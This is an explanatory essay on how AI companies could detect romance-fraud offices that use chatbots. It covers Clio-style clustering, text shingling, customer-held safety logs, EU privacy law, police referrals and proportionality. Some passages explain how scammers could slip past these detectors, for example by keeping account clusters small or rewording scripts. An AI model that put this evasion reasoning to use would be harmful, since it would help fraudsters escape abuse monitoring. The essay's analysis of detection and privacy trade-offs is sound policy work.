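Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in 2024, shows analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system sorts similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio then deletes clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any whose description still contains private information. If a cluster looks suspicious, the safety team can investigate it further.

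*Clio* reports that its system recovered the true topics of 19,476 artificial chats with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines.

A scam office would be harder to find this way. The invented office has only five chatbot accounts, so Clio might delete its cluster for being too small. The summaries would also omit the names and personal histories that could reveal one persona writing to many people. Clio might then show only a large cluster called something like "help with romantic messages", made up mostly of sincere users. The paper's published results also exclude business customers, and an autonomous persona would normally run on a business account.

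A company could also keep risk scores and delete the text. The running ratio described earlier needs only one number for each conversation. But deleting the text makes the detector's mistakes harder to correct. If the company learns in June that scammers have started posing as furniture makers, it can't rescore messages it deleted in May. Someone appealing a ban also can't show that a score of 900 came from a harmless joke if the company has deleted the message.

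For one of its models, Google Cloud turns logs into what it calls "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping fragments of a text, which software can convert into codes and compare. One common measure of similarity is

shared fragments ÷ all distinct fragments.

"I kept thinking about you" and "I kept thinking about her" each contain three three-word fragments. Two of the four distinct fragments appear in both, so the sentences are 50% similar. Comparing messages this way could expose an office that sends the same script to hundreds of people, without anyone reading the messages. But "You've been on my mind" shares no fragments with either sentence, and a chatbot can reword a script for every target. Google has not published how well its version works, and the company uses the logs for every kind of abuse, not just fraud.

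The newest designs leave the text with the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores it either on the customer's systems or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and now lists it as an API option.

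Anthropic's equivalent is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic. The flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

Both designs suit an honest bank that wants to know whether a thief has stolen an employee's login. They suit romance fraud less well because the customer may be the scammer, or a developer who profits from scammers. If an alert went only to such a customer, the scammers could learn what to change. OpenAI's version is better here because the company still receives enough information to consider banning the customer. But its staff can't read the messages to check whether the alert is right, so a wrongly accused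 customer may have to hand over the private messages that the system was meant to protect.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would give a scam office time to move.

Detectors that run on the user's phone, such as WhatsApp's Scam Alert, don't send any messages to the company. But Helen's phone holds only her own chats, so a detector on it can't find the other 39 women.

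### The law on scanning and profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data, and Britain has a similar law. A fraud score is a form of profiling under the GDPR because software uses personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour or reliability. The regulation allows profiling if the company has a legal basis, such as a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Its preamble lists fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest. Google relies on this basis when it checks Gemini app data for fraud and abuse.

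The company must also use only the data it needs and delete it when it no longer needs it. It normally has to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, with exceptions such as when telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider that holds Helen's pasted messages would probably rely on an exception, since it may not know who she is.

Months of romantic messages will contain data about both people's health, sex life or sexual orientation. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify using it. A detector that compares jobs and home towns is therefore easier to defend than one that also records a target's illness.

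People also have a right, with exceptions, not to face a decision made entirely by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Closing an account that someone needs for work could qualify, but a short limit on new contacts probably would not. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a company might not avoid the rule by having an employee approve every ban the software recommends.

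Messages between people have additional protection under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which has covered apps such as WhatsApp since December 2020. It forbids intercepting or monitoring private messages unless the users consent or a law allows it. This rule covers Mark's messages to Helen, but probably not a chat with a provider's own bot, because that chat is not between two people.

The EU dispute over message scanning concerns an exception to that rule. In 2021 lawmakers temporarily allowed services to scan messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse, and in 2024 they extended the permission to 3 April 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics called "chat control", that would have let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to scan messages. The European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to suspects and exclude encrypted messages. In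 November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position but proposed making the voluntary permission permanent.

The 2021 exception and the proposed permanent law both concern child abuse, so neither permits a company to search messages for romance fraud. A service in the EU would do better to ask for consent, which it could do by offering an optional detector on the user's phone. Even then, it is unclear whether Helen can consent for Mark, who might object to software reading his messages even if he is sincere.

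### When companies call the police

OpenAI's published rule for ChatGPT is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In a Florida case that began in March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software detected the threats, its staff reviewed them, and the company reported him to the FBI.

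In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of a Florida man's messages to ChatGPT, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which also notes that such referrals are still rare. The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that detectives compared the man's chats with texts he had sent the woman. The comparison mattered because people tell chatbots things that aren't true. According to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), he claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

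The sheriff's copy of the chats left out ChatGPT's replies, but the man's prompts still described the woman's hobbies and the places she often visited. Leaving out the replies would not protect fraud targets any better, because scam workers paste the targets' messages into their prompts.

In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police because reviewers found no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the account. Only after the attacker's name became public did OpenAI discover that the same person had opened a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had not linked to the first.

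Ordinary fraud doesn't meet OpenAI's published threshold because the company wrote its criteria for violence. A man who plans to ask Helen for £4,000 next month poses no imminent physical danger. Similarly, the US Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, though it is not settled how the Act applies to chatbots.

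Some scam cases could still qualify for emergency disclosure. A worker in a compound might describe a beating, or a manager might use the chatbot to draft a threat. OpenAI does report some fraud, and it shared information about the Poipet network with the authorities. But a report on an organisation that investigators have studied differs from an emergency disclosure about one user.

Slow fraud usually leaves time for a better procedure. The provider can preserve the log and tell the police it exists, and the police can ask a court for permission to read it. This would be too slow for a target who is about to send her savings, but her bank could act sooner than the police.

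*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes requiring reports of serious online threats. It acknowledges that officers might visit people who have broken no law, and that such visits can escalate and cause serious harm. To address this, it proposes that experts screen the reports first. Extending the requirement to fraud would be risky, since companies facing penalties for failing to report would have a reason to report doubtful cases.

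### Is account-level monitoring proportionate?

A measure is proportionate if its benefits justify the intrusion. Account-level monitoring meets this test only if slow fraud does serious harm, monitoring prevents some of it, no less intrusive method would work as well, and safeguards keep the intrusion small.

Few people would dispute the harm these scams cause, given billions of dollars in reported losses and compounds full of captive workers. Critics can argue that monitoring should be judged by how many innocent people it affects, rather than by the total harm from scams. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, a company has to analyse 9,999 innocent accounts for each guilty one. How much this matters depends on how intrusive it is for software to analyse messages that no person reads. Software is less intrusive than a human reader, but it still creates a privacy risk because the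 analysis requires a stored record that someone could open later.

Monitoring would certainly reduce users' privacy, but the number of frauds it would prevent is unknown. Anthropic's dating-app case is some evidence that it works, though nobody has published a trial of account-level detection on slow scams, and most of the leads that companies have disclosed came from outsiders. Scammers can also switch to models on their own computers, and monitoring would then mostly cover honest people and careless criminals.

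The strongest objection to the third claim is that a company could wait for a lead from a victim or another company. Starting from known suspects worked far better in Khilar's experiments than searching all traffic, and it would leave most users' messages unread. But the company must still have the history when the lead arrives, and a lead about Mark may come a month after his first message. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against constantly analyzing everyone's conversations than against keeping a short, locked log. Waiting for victims' reports also means that some people lose money before the company acts.

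Safeguards can include short retention, a small group of reviewers, a permanent record of each access and a right of appeal. But companies can change their own rules. Anthropic introduced compulsory retention for its strongest models in June 2026 and was offering exemptions by September. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police reports within months. Both changes may have been improvements, but they show that users can't rely on today's policy staying in force for as long as their messages are stored.

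A company may also use data for a purpose other than the one that justified keeping it. A clause in Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, reproduced by ConductAtlas, allows the company to use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. The permitted uses include better detection of harmful content, which is close to the original purpose. But when a scam worker pastes in a target's messages, the target has no chance to opt out. Courts and governments can also demand stored messages for reasons unrelated to fraud.

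Monitoring may also discourage people from speaking freely. Huxiu compares the Florida case with *Tarasoff*, the 1970s California case that established therapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. If people expect to be reported, some who need help may stop asking for it. Fraud targets could react the same way. If Helen is ashamed of what she has told Mark and believes that strangers will read their conversation, she may not paste it into a chatbot to ask whether he is genuine. None of the companies has measured how often this happens.

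A company could make its safeguards easier to judge by publishing how many accounts its reviewers examined for fraud, how many of those turned out not to be involved in fraud, and how often the company used their messages for anything else.
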